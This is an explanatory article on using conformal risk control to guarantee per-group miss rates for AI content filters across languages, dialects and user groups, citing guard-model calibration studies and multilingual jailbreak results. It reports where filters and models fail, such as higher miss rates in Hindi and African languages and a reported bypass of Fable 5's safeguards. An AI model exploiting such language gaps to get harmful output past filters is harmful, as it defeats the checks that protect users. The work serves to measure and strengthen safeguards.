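# Per-group miss-rate guarantees for AI content filters: conformal risk control across languages, dialects and user groups

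## What a content filter does and what conformal calibration promises

A content filter is a program that checks an AI model's output before users see it and blocks whatever looks harmful. Every filter misses some harmful outputs, and it may make more mistakes for some groups of users than for others. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting a filter's cut-off so that the share of harmful outputs it misses stays, on average, below a limit the operator chooses in advance. Running the method separately for each language, dialect or kind of user gives a per-group guarantee, in which the same limit holds within every group.

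### How a filter decides, and how it goes wrong

Many filters for AI text are guard models, which are language models trained to judge text instead of writing it. A guard model reads an output, often together with the prompt behind it, and produces a harm score, a number that rises with the likelihood of harm. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any output that scores at or above it. Blocking can mean a refusal or something milder. For example, when a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, a less capable Claude model answers the request instead.

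The filter can make two kinds of error: passing a harmful output, which is a miss (a false negative), or blocking a harmless one, which is over-blocking (a false positive). The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the filter passes, and the over-blocking rate is the share of harmless outputs that it blocks. Because the two rates have different denominators, the total volume of blocking is a poor guide to either. A filter that blocks 1% of all traffic may miss nearly every harmful output or almost none.

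Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Lowering it makes the filter block everything it blocked before, plus the outputs whose scores lie between the new and old thresholds. The filter catches any harmful outputs in that range but also blocks any harmless ones by mistake. The miss rate therefore cannot increase, and the over-blocking rate cannot decrease.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and misses, though for email screening and not for AI output. They had Claude Sonnet 4 score messages from public email collections, then recalibrated the threshold to flag fewer legitimate emails. False alarms fell from 40 to 8 per thousand legitimate emails, but the share of bad emails missed doubled, from 6.2% to 12.5%. Scores from the language models took only 10 or 11 distinct values, so the threshold could move only in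 jumps.

Lowering both errors at once requires a better score. Fable 5 went on sale with a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost all biology queries. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on rules that described benign uses in more detail. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model in testing. Anthropic's only statement about misses was that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without miss rates from before and after the retraining, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better scores and how much from a more lenient boundary.

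### Releases that depend on filters

By late 2026, filters had become a condition for releasing the most capable models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone because classifiers guarded it, and limited Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards removed, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

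Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls that caution a "safety margin". The classifiers, which watch both requests and outputs, deliberately block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get past. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than at any earlier launch, but Amazon researchers still found a way around the safeguards. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on both models days after the release. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it does not estimate the miss rate over all the harmful requests that users might send.

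In November, filters instead delayed the release of new models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out voluntary steps that the company was taking to slow down. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The passage does not quantify that standard. One candidate measure is a ceiling on the miss rate, provided that someone can show the filter stays under it.

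### Why the filter's own confidence is not a guarantee

If a guard model assigns an output a 95% probability of being harmful, the operator can't assume that this figure is the actual risk. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how such figures are computed. The guard model computes a weight for each possible next word, and software rescales the weights of the verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", until they add up to one. This calculation does not guarantee that the resulting probability matches how often the verdict is right.

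Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A bin with 95% average confidence and 75% accuracy has a gap of 20 points. Liu and colleagues ran nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for judging responses, and several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. On prompts built from jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat safeguards), the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are correct. ECE also varied with the source of the text. Llama-Guard's was 10.5% on responses written by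 Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses written by another model, Solar.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model that chooses whichever label, safe or unsafe, better explains the text. Its average ECE was 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a strong conventional competitor. Adding a second model to judge the first does not solve the problem either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision is correct, using 13 datasets held out from training, and the best pairing still had an ECE of 0.206.

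The results of Lek and colleagues also show that a badly calibrated score can still rank items well. On one set of AI responses, the small guard model ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.94 out of 100 on a measure of how well it ranks harmful items above harmless ones, but its F1 score at the customary threshold of 0.5 was 26.19. The threshold was in the wrong place, probably far too high, since the model rarely raised false alarms on harmless prompts in a separate test. Labelled data can be used to correct the threshold without retraining the model.

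Even perfect calibration does not determine a filter's miss rate. Calibration is about how likely an output is to be harmful given its score, while the miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that score below the threshold. Suppose a filter scores 10,000 outputs at 0.01 and another 100 at 0.9, and both scores exactly match the fraction of outputs that are harmful. The first batch then contains 100 harmful outputs and the second contains 90. A threshold of 0.5 catches the 90 and misses the 100, so the miss rate is 53%.

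### The calibration set and the shuffled deck

Conformal methods leave the filter's scores unchanged and use a calibration set to choose the threshold. The operator builds this set from outputs that people have labelled harmful or harmless and that were not used to train the filter. "Calibration" here means setting the threshold, which differs from its meaning in the guard-model studies, and the scores need not become accurate probabilities. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing the approach in the late 1990s as conformal prediction, which attaches to a model's prediction a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended it to other kinds of error, including the false negative rate.

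The guarantee assumes that the $n$ calibration examples and the next example are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. If someone shuffled all $n+1$ examples, their scores would give no clue about which one came last. Independent draws from a single unchanging source are exchangeable. A jailbreak that somebody invents after the operator has collected the calibration set violates the assumption because it comes from a different source.

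The central idea is a counting argument. Suppose the calibration set holds nine harmful outputs and a tenth is about to arrive. Under exchangeability, the new output is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked by score, so its chance of ranking lowest is one in ten. If the threshold is the lowest of the nine calibration scores, the filter misses the new output only when it ranks lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%. With 99 harmful examples, a threshold at the lowest score reduces this limit to 1%, while an operator who accepts 10% can raise the threshold to the tenth-lowest score and block less. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses the same step. Given the $n+1$ examples without their order, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. The proof also requires an error that moves in only one direction as the threshold moves, which is true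 of misses.

Practitioners call such a guarantee distribution-free because it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed or how good the model is. *CORA* (2026) relies on this property to limit how often an AI agent operating a phone carries out harmful actions. Under exchangeability, the bound holds on average regardless of the quality of the model's raw probabilities. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on medical images, where a model marked the pixels belonging to gut polyps and was allowed to miss 10% of them on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average share missed was 9.87%.

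A distribution-free guarantee on the miss rate can still be useless in practice, because a poor filter can meet it by over-blocking. If a filter's scores were pure noise, the method would find a valid threshold for a 5% miss rate, but that threshold would block about 95% of all outputs, including harmless ones.

### Everyone together, each group, each output

The counting argument leaves open whose outputs are in the deck. With everybody's outputs shuffled together, the result is a marginal guarantee, a promise about the average over all users and outputs. Write $S$ for the harm score, $t$ for the threshold and $\alpha$ for the target level, the miss rate that the operator promises not to exceed. The marginal guarantee is

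$$P(S < t \mid \text{harmful}) \le \alpha,$$

where the probability also averages over the random draw of the calibration set. An average can hide a lot. If 95% of harmful outputs come from a large group with a miss rate of 4%, and 5% come from a small group with a miss rate of 24%, the overall miss rate is exactly 5%. A filter with a 5% target has kept its promise, and the small group sees nearly a quarter of its harmful outputs get through.

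A group-conditional guarantee asks for the same bound inside each named group $g$:

$$P(S < t_g \mid \text{harmful}, G = g) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g.$$

The simplest way to get a per-group guarantee is to split the calibration data by group and set a threshold $t_g$ from each part. Vovk and co-workers named this version Mondrian, after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases consist of rectangles that do not overlap. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that call outside software tools. Each call has several fields, and the method sorts the fields by role, gives each role its own threshold and risk limit, and pools the high-risk roles that it cannot certify on their own. It needs exchangeability only among fields with the same role. Similarly, if a content filter has a threshold for each language and the product attracts many more speakers of one language,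 the marginal guarantee may fail because the overall mix of outputs has changed, but the per-language guarantees still hold as long as the distribution of outputs within each language stays the same.

If we kept splitting until every group held a single output, the guarantee would become individual, with a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ for each harmful text. A worried user would presumably want this, but Vovk showed in 2012, and Rina Foygel Barber and co-authors showed again in 2021, that no distribution-free method can provide it in general and remain informative.

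The reason is that the calibration set holds no evidence about a text so specific that it almost certainly does not appear there. A distribution-free guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, including one in which the text is harmful, and a calibration set of ordinary size would look practically the same whether the text is harmful or harmless. So the filter has to block the text with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in both cases. The same applies to every other such text, so a 5% target would force the filter to block about 95% of harmless outputs. Strictly, the theorem covers only inputs that have no chance of occurring twice, but long AI outputs come close enough to have the same problem.

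Barber and co-authors also tried a weaker requirement, that the bound hold for every possible group making up at least some fixed share of the population, without anyone listing the groups. This is hardly any easier to meet. In general, a method can do little better than run the ordinary marginal procedure with the target multiplied by that share. For a 10% target and groups as small as 5% of the population, the overall miss rate would have to be 0.5%. The requirement is easier to meet when the collection of groups is limited, so per-group methods start with a list that the operator fixes before calibration, in which each group has its own labelled harmful examples.

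## Stating the promise: which misses count, and how sure to be

"At most 5% of harm gets through" could mean that the filter misses at most 5% of harmful outputs, or that missed harmful outputs make up at most 5% of all outputs. If 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, the second reading allows all of them through, twenty times as many as the first. Before calibrating anything, the operator has to decide what to divide by, what counts as one case, whether severity matters, whose judgement defines harm, and how sure to be of the result.

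### What to divide by

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter blocks 700 of the harmful outputs and 1,000 harmless ones, so 300 harmful outputs get through. There are three ways to turn those 300 into a rate:

| Rate | Formula | This filter | A filter that blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed harm as a share of all traffic | P(passed and harmful) | 0.3% | 1% |
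| Miss rate | P(passed, given harmful) | 30% | 100% |
| Harm as a share of passed outputs | P(harmful, given passed) | 0.31% | 1% |

A filter that blocks nothing meets a 1% limit on either of the rates that come out near 0.3%, but it fails the same limit on the miss rate because it misses everything it should block.

The share of all outputs that are harmful and pass the filter equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of outputs that are harmful. A single limit on this quantity therefore allows different miss rates in different groups. With a limit of 0.5%, the filter may miss every harmful output in a language where 0.5% of outputs are harmful, but it must catch at least 95% of them in a language where 10% are harmful.

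*CORA*, the safeguard for phone-operating agents, limits this all-traffic rate. Its loss is 1 when the agent carries out a harmful action and 0 otherwise, so every harmless action lowers the average. In a test on 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% limit, every fixed threshold tested was well under the limit, with harmful actions carried out in 0.56% to 1.86% of steps. Calibration produced a looser threshold, at which the agent carried out harmful actions in 2.42% of steps (26 steps). That is a legitimate use of the budget, since the looser threshold also let the agent do more without interruption. But the 2.42% doesn't measure what share of the harmful actions the safeguard stopped.

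The paper also describes a 1% setting as ensuring that on average no more than 1% of "autonomous actions" are harmful, which refers to executed actions rather than all proposed ones. On the harmful half of CORA's benchmark, harmful executed actions made up 4.37% of all steps but 5.34% of executed steps, so they would meet a 5% limit measured over all steps but exceed one measured over executed steps.

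Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, deliberately limits the error rate among released outputs. This makes sense for tasks such as extracting names from text, where models often fail. If the unfiltered error rate is $\mu$ and the target is a smaller number $\alpha$, any method has to withhold at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of the outputs. For a small model with 42% error and a 10% target, that is 35.6%. In content filtering, harm is usually rare enough that $\mu$ is already below $\alpha$, so the limit requires no blocking.

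The operator limits the miss rate itself by calibrating only on harmful examples. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, do this for a filter that vets a robot's planned moves. They rank the scores of held-out unsafe moves and set the threshold so that a new unsafe move has at most a chosen probability of getting through. The calculation doesn't use safe moves, so their number doesn't affect the threshold.

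A miss-rate guarantee therefore still holds when harm becomes more or less common. If harmful outputs triple but are of the same kinds as before, the bound is still valid, although three times as much harm reaches users. An operator who cares about the volume of harm has to track it separately. The guarantee depends, however, on calibration examples that represent all harmful outputs, including those the current filter passes. If staff gather examples only from blocked outputs, the low-scoring harmful ones will be missing and the new threshold will be too high.

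### Outputs, conversations or people

With 99 examples of harmful outputs and the threshold at their lowest score, the counting argument gives a miss rate of at most 1%. Suppose, though, that the examples came from nine conversations, eleven from each, and that all eleven in a conversation have the same score because the user kept repeating one trick. The 99 examples then count as only nine separate ones, so the limit for a harmful output from a new conversation is 10%.

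Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, treat the general problem, using the example of a study that samples classrooms and then several children in each. Shuffling whole classrooms, or the children within one classroom, leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but swapping children between classrooms may change it, because classmates resemble each other. Their method gives every classroom the same total weight and splits it among the children. The resulting guarantee covers one child from a new classroom, and its precision depends on the number of classrooms, not on how many children each one holds. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, offer a simpler method that draws one observation at random from each cluster. They recommend repeating the draw when coverage guarantees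 matter. For a content filter, the clusters would be conversations or users.

CORA partly addresses this problem by keeping whole episodes together when splitting its data into training, calibration and test sets, which stops near-copies from leaking between sets. But its calibration formula still counts individual steps, so steps from the same episode remain dependent within the calibration set.

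The choice of unit also changes what the operator promises. If a conversation contains 20 harmful outputs and the filter misses 5% of harmful outputs, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% if the misses are independent, but only 5% if the filter either misses all 20 or catches all 20. For instructions on making a weapon, one leak may be enough to cause harm, so it is sensible to count the whole conversation as missed if any harmful output passes. For insults, the share that gets through may be a better measure. In their polyp experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues computed a share of this kind separately for each image, so a small polyp counted as much as a large one.

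Counting by user means that a person who extracts a thousand harmful outputs counts once. This keeps one persistent attacker from dominating the calibration, but it also gives little weight to the harm the attacker causes. The choice of unit is likely to matter most in small language groups, where a few heavy users may account for most of the labelled harm.

Conversation-level rates can also bring back the dilution that the miss rate avoids. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, calibrated a system that predicts changes in a speaker's emotion and can withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. They used the dialogue as the unit because turns within a dialogue depend on each other, and they counted a dialogue without predictions as having zero error. On one corpus, with one of their models, the average error was 8% to 14%, within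 every target. Among dialogues with at least one prediction, the average was 51% to 57%. A content filter's miss rate would be diluted in the same way if the average included conversations that contain no harm.

### Rude remarks and bomb recipes

With a yes/no loss, a rude remark and a working bomb recipe count as equally bad misses. Conformal risk control also works with graded losses, if they are bounded above and never rise when the operator lowers the threshold. An operator could score each passed output from 0 to 1 by severity, score blocked outputs 0, and limit the average. But the average can stay low despite a rare disastrous miss if most other cases are trivial.

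Finance has two standard measures for this. Value at risk (VaR) at level $\beta$ is the loss that a share $\beta$ of cases do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst $1-\beta$ of cases. Suppose 90 of 100 cases have severity 0, nine have 0.2 and one has 1. The mean is 0.028. VaR at the 90% level is 0, and it would stay at 0 however bad the worst ten cases became. CVaR at the same level is the average of those ten, 0.28. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer CVaR for this reason and show how to calibrate a toxicity cut-off to it.

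A severity scale requires people to agree on how many missed insults are as bad as one missed bomb recipe. An operator can avoid some of that argument by making a separate yes/no promise for each kind of harm, with a stricter limit for the most serious kinds, but each promise then needs its own labelled examples.

### Whose judgement counts as harm

The same paper by Chen and colleagues tests what happens when a machine toxicity scorer disagrees with human judgement. They took 10,000 prompts, generated 40 responses to each with the language model LLaMA 2 7B, and kept a varied subset of reasonable quality. For each cut-off on the machine score, they found the worst human score among the responses below it. They then chose the highest cut-off at which an upper confidence bound on the tail risk stayed within the target. In use, the system generates responses until one scores below the cut-off.

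Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers took the "human" scores from Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier. For the machine scorer, they retrained Detoxify on skewed samples of comments, producing three versions whose rankings correlated with the "human" ranking at 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. CVaR stayed within the target for all three scorers, and the system generated fewer responses before finding an acceptable one when the scorer agreed more closely with the "human" scores.

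A poor scorer need not break the guarantee, but meeting the guarantee then takes more regeneration. A filter that blocks outputs instead of regenerating them would over-block. The experiment is less informative about human disagreement, since Detoxify gives each text one fixed score. The tightest version of the method has only an asymptotic guarantee, which becomes exact as the number of calibration prompts grows. Two alternatives have guarantees that hold at any sample size, but they were more cautious and needed more regeneration.

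Raters disagree, and most datasets resolve the disagreement by majority vote. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) points out that this can silence under-represented groups. Disagreement can reflect a real difference in how people perceive a comment, but it can also come from careless labelling or missing context, and it is hard to tell which. The paper cites advice to use at least 12 to 15 raters per item, from varied backgrounds.

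In a miss-rate guarantee, "harmful" means whatever the labelling procedure marks as harmful. Suppose two of five raters speak a dialect in which a phrase is a slur, and the other three find it harmless. A majority vote would label the output harmless, so passing it would not count as a miss. The filter could let every such phrase through and still meet the guarantee for speakers of that dialect. The operator could recruit raters from the group concerned, treat an output as harmful when any two raters object, or use the share of objecting raters as a severity score. Each option changes the guarantee, so the operator has to pick one before calibration.

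Plain labelling errors also do damage, in ways that depend on their direction. Suppose raters overlook the 100 subtlest of 1,000 harmful outputs, and the filter also gives those 100 low scores. A threshold that misses 5% of the 900 outputs labelled harmful lets through 45 of them plus the 100 that raters overlooked, so the true miss rate is 14.5%. If raters instead mark harmless low-scoring outputs as harmful, the threshold falls and the filter blocks too many harmless outputs.

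Models increasingly do the labelling. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters false claims out of image descriptions, and for two of its three tasks GPT-5.4 labelled which claims were false. One person checked 372 of these labels and agreed with 86%. CORA's evaluation uses a model judge, and for two of the three kinds of harm the judge's instructions are to allow an action when the evidence is insufficient. This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it tends to lower the measured harm rate. With labels like these, the guarantee applies to harm as the judge model labels it, and only a comparison with human labels can show how well that matches harm as people see it.

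### On average, or with a stated confidence

Even a perfectly labelled calibration set is a random sample, and an unlucky sample gives a bad threshold. Conformal methods handle this in two ways, and a safety officer should know which one is being offered.

With an average guarantee, the officer can say, "If we repeated this exercise many times, with new calibration examples and a new threshold each time, the miss rate would average at most 5%." With a high-probability guarantee, the officer can say, "There was at most a 10% chance that our procedure would give a threshold with a miss rate above 5%." Only the high-probability guarantee limits the risk that the threshold now in use has a miss rate above 5%, and it doesn't limit how far above 5% that rate could be.

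The difference is large when examples are scarce. With 99 independently drawn harmful examples and no tied scores, a threshold at the fifth-lowest score satisfies the 5% average guarantee, but its true miss rate has a 44% chance of exceeding 5% and roughly a 10% chance of exceeding 8%. An operator who calibrates 20 languages this way should expect about nine of them to exceed 5%. To be 90% sure of staying under 5% with the same 99 examples, the operator must lower the threshold to the second-lowest score. The average miss rate then drops to 2%, and the filter blocks more harmless outputs.

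Experiments show this spread too. In the polyp study, the miss rate had a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across random splits, so many single splits would have exceeded the target even though the average did not. Wen and colleagues met their target on average in all 12 settings they tested. In one setting with a 20% target, the average error was 16.5%, but only half of the 20 splits had an error of 20% or less. Some of that scatter is measurement noise, because the corpus had only 68 usable test dialogues.

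*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) argues that safety-critical uses such as medical imaging need the high-probability guarantee, because an average gives no control over any particular trial. The same applies to content filters, since an operator typically deploys one threshold per group and keeps it for a while. The average guarantee suits someone who recalibrates often, or who oversees many systems and cares about their average miss rate.

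Papers use the name "conformal risk control" for both average and high-probability guarantees. The original method by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives an average guarantee. Kotte uses the name for a high-probability bound on the error among released outputs, which also has a different denominator from a miss-rate guarantee. Atabuzzaman and colleagues use it for a high-probability bound too. With 400 calibration prompts and a nominal 10% target, correcting for the many thresholds they try raises their limit to 17%, with 90% confidence. They then restate this as a guarantee that at least 83% of retained claims are factual "in expectation", which leaves out the confidence level. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, is clearer. It uses the original method to control hallucinations and a different procedure, Learn-Then-Test, to control omissions, and its appendix states which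 guarantee is which. Readers can usually tell which kind a paper gives by looking for a second parameter, often written $\delta$, next to the target $\alpha$. If there is none, the guarantee is probably an average.

Someone promising the same limit to several groups also has to state whether the confidence applies to each group separately or to all of them at once. At 90% confidence per language, two of 20 languages could exceed the limit without breaking the promise.

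### A complete promise

An operator with six languages, worried about harms where a single leak is enough, might write:

> In each of our six listed languages, the filter lets one or more harmful outputs through in at most 5% of the conversations that contain at least one. An output is harmful if most members of a panel of 15 speakers of that language would label it so under version 3 of our content policy, and all harmful outputs count equally. For each language separately, our calibration procedure had at least a 90% chance of producing a threshold that meets the 5% limit. The promise applies as long as new harmful conversations in that language come from the same source as the ones we used for calibration.

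## Choosing the groups: languages, dialects and kinds of user

A miss-rate guarantee for each of six listed languages applies to each language as a whole, not to every group of its speakers. A filter can meet the guarantee in all six languages and still work badly on one regional dialect, or for users who mix two languages in a sentence, leaving those users exposed. The choice of groups should therefore start from evidence about where the filter's errors differ.

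Harm reaches a user when the generating model produces a harmful output and the filter misses it. If the model goes along with a share $q_g$ of harmful requests in group $g$, and the filter's miss rate in that group is $m_g$, then the share of harmful requests that end in harm reaching the user is $q_g \times m_g$. Much of the published evidence comes from studies of jailbreaks and refusals, which measure $q_g$, while a miss-rate guarantee limits only $m_g$.

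### Filters lose accuracy outside English

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report miss rates by language in *HaloGuard 2.0*, whereas comparable papers often give only F1 scores. They trained a small guard model to judge responses in 17 languages and tested it on 1,709 conversations, each rendered in all 17. About a sixth of the responses are harmful, or roughly 284 per language. The guard missed 4.6% of them in English (about 13) and 22.2% in Hindi (about 63). Its miss rate over all 17 languages was 7.5%, so Hindi accounted for over a sixth of the misses, though it made up only one-seventeenth of the test.

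With 284 harmful responses, sampling error on the Hindi figure is about five percentage points either way, too little to explain the gap. Two other problems bias the measured miss rates in opposite directions. The developers generated extra training data from the guard's failures on this same benchmark, so its miss rates on fresh text are probably higher. Translation can also make a text harmless while its "harmful" label stays, and a guard that correctly passes such a text is counted as missing it. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) found this in a test of generating models, where two of the 19 "harmful" prompts accepted in Latvian had become harmless in translation.

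African languages show larger losses. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from adversarial questions by 155 experts in six African countries, among them health workers, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave, and two other models wrote one dialogue that obeys the rules and one that breaks them. Google Translate then put rules and dialogues into ten African languages. After discarding poor translations, the researchers had 2,307 test items, on which they ran eight guard models and seven general-purpose ones. Some of the guards' F1 scores were:

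| Guard model | All in English | African-language dialogue, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

F1 combines misses and false alarms, so it can fall without an increase in misses. CultureGuard's F1 dropped by 20 points outside English, yet Abdullahi and colleagues found that it missed the largest share of violations in English. Its false alarms must therefore have increased outside English. The error rates by language also count both kinds of error. With everything translated, they were 24% in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, though the Nyanja test has only 39 dialogues.

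A filter can also do well in languages it wasn't trained on. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, ran them through the multilingual language model XLM-R, and sorted the languages into eight clusters by how similar the model's internal representations were. They then trained a filter on 13 well-resourced languages drawn from those clusters. On 11 low-resource languages outside the training set, the larger version's average F1 ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, compared with 86.3 in English. But the non-English training and test data were both machine-translated, which probably raised the filter's scores. It scored 81.8 and 56.8 on two test sets that reflect local norms.

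The size of the gap depends heavily on the filter. *Exstill* (2026) compares guard models on responses in English and five other languages. Llama Guard 4 fell from an F1 of 68.1 to 60.1, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B fell only from 83.7 to 82.5. On harmful prompts, *SingGuard* (2026) describes several guards that raise few false alarms outside English because they flag less. Their overall accuracy looks good, but the share of harm they catch falls sharply. Operators also can't rely on general impressions of which languages are hard. Bansal and Mishra class Hindi as well-resourced, but HaloGuard performed worse on it than on any of the other 16 languages.

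### For many generating models the gap has closed or reversed

Some studies of generative models still find, as early work suggested, that safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports compliance rates for harmful requests of 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba and 87.9% in Bashkir. In *LSR* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but about 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language. That test used 14 requests per language, so each request changes the rate by about seven points, but the gap of 55 points is much larger than that.

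Two larger studies disagree. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They collected ten answers to every prompt from each of 61 model configurations (a configuration is a model with particular sampling settings), about 1.9 million answers in all. To separate the possible causes of failure, they borrowed item response theory from educational testing, which distinguishes a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. Their model for the chance that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

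$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket is ability: $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety and $\delta_{jL}$ its adjustment in that language. The second is difficulty: $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is in English, $\gamma_L$ how much harder the language makes every prompt, and $\tau_{iL}$ any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

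Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Since most models appear at several sampling settings, these 22 represent only six or seven models. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the low-resource prompts explained less than one point of its rates, so the reversal is real for Grok. It is limited to particular model families, though, and GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

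An average for a language can also hide difficulty with particular topics. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts tested for this were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's overall difficulty, compared with 17% to 27% in most of the other languages. Prompts about theft and weapons stood out. Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$, though it produced some of the extreme cases, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car".

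In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated MultiJail with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. On average, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. The gap was at most 0.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but it was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also reports a gap within one point for Google's frontier models, but it lists a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

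The paper reports that the average gap of 2.3 points is not statistically significant ($p = 0.24$). A test that treated all 81,900 answers as independent would give a much smaller p-value, because 2.3 points would be about six standard errors. The answers aren't independent, because the same prompts and models recur, so the right p-value lies somewhere in between. Either way, the gap is small on average but large for some models.

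### Why both findings can be true

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages. "Low-resource" means something quite different for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which each have tens of millions of speakers, than for Bashkir or Igala. The style of attack also matters. In their main experiment, Lee, Maurya and colleagues wrote elaborate jailbreaks in English and had native speakers translate them into Korean. Most of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean. When the researchers reduced the jailbreaks to plain requests, closed models still complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean, but open models complied 6.0 points more often. The jailbreaks had been refined against American models, and translation may have made them less effective.

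The main reason, though, is that these studies tested generative models, so their results are weak evidence about filters. The guard models in the language comparisons are mostly small, and many were trained on English data or translations of it. Abdullahi and colleagues found that larger models generally handled African languages better, but the 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the 20B version when everything was in an African language.

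Harmful requests can succeed more often in a language where the generating model complies with fewer of them, if the filter misses enough of the harmful outputs in that language. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests in English and 12% in Hindi, and the filter misses 5% of the harmful outputs in English and 22% in Hindi. Then 1.0% of harmful requests succeed in English and 2.6% in Hindi, although an operator who tested only the generating model would conclude that Hindi was safer.

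### Dialects, mixed languages and local rules

Evidence on dialects is older and thinner. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) tested toxicity classifiers on tweets in African American English. Across four pooled datasets, a standard classifier wrongly flagged 30.0% of harmless tweets in the dialect and 4.6% of those in standard American English. It missed 0.8% of toxic tweets in the dialect and 15.6% in standard American English. The classifier therefore over-blocked dialect speakers, and a filter calibrated to the same miss rate for both groups could use a higher threshold for the dialect.

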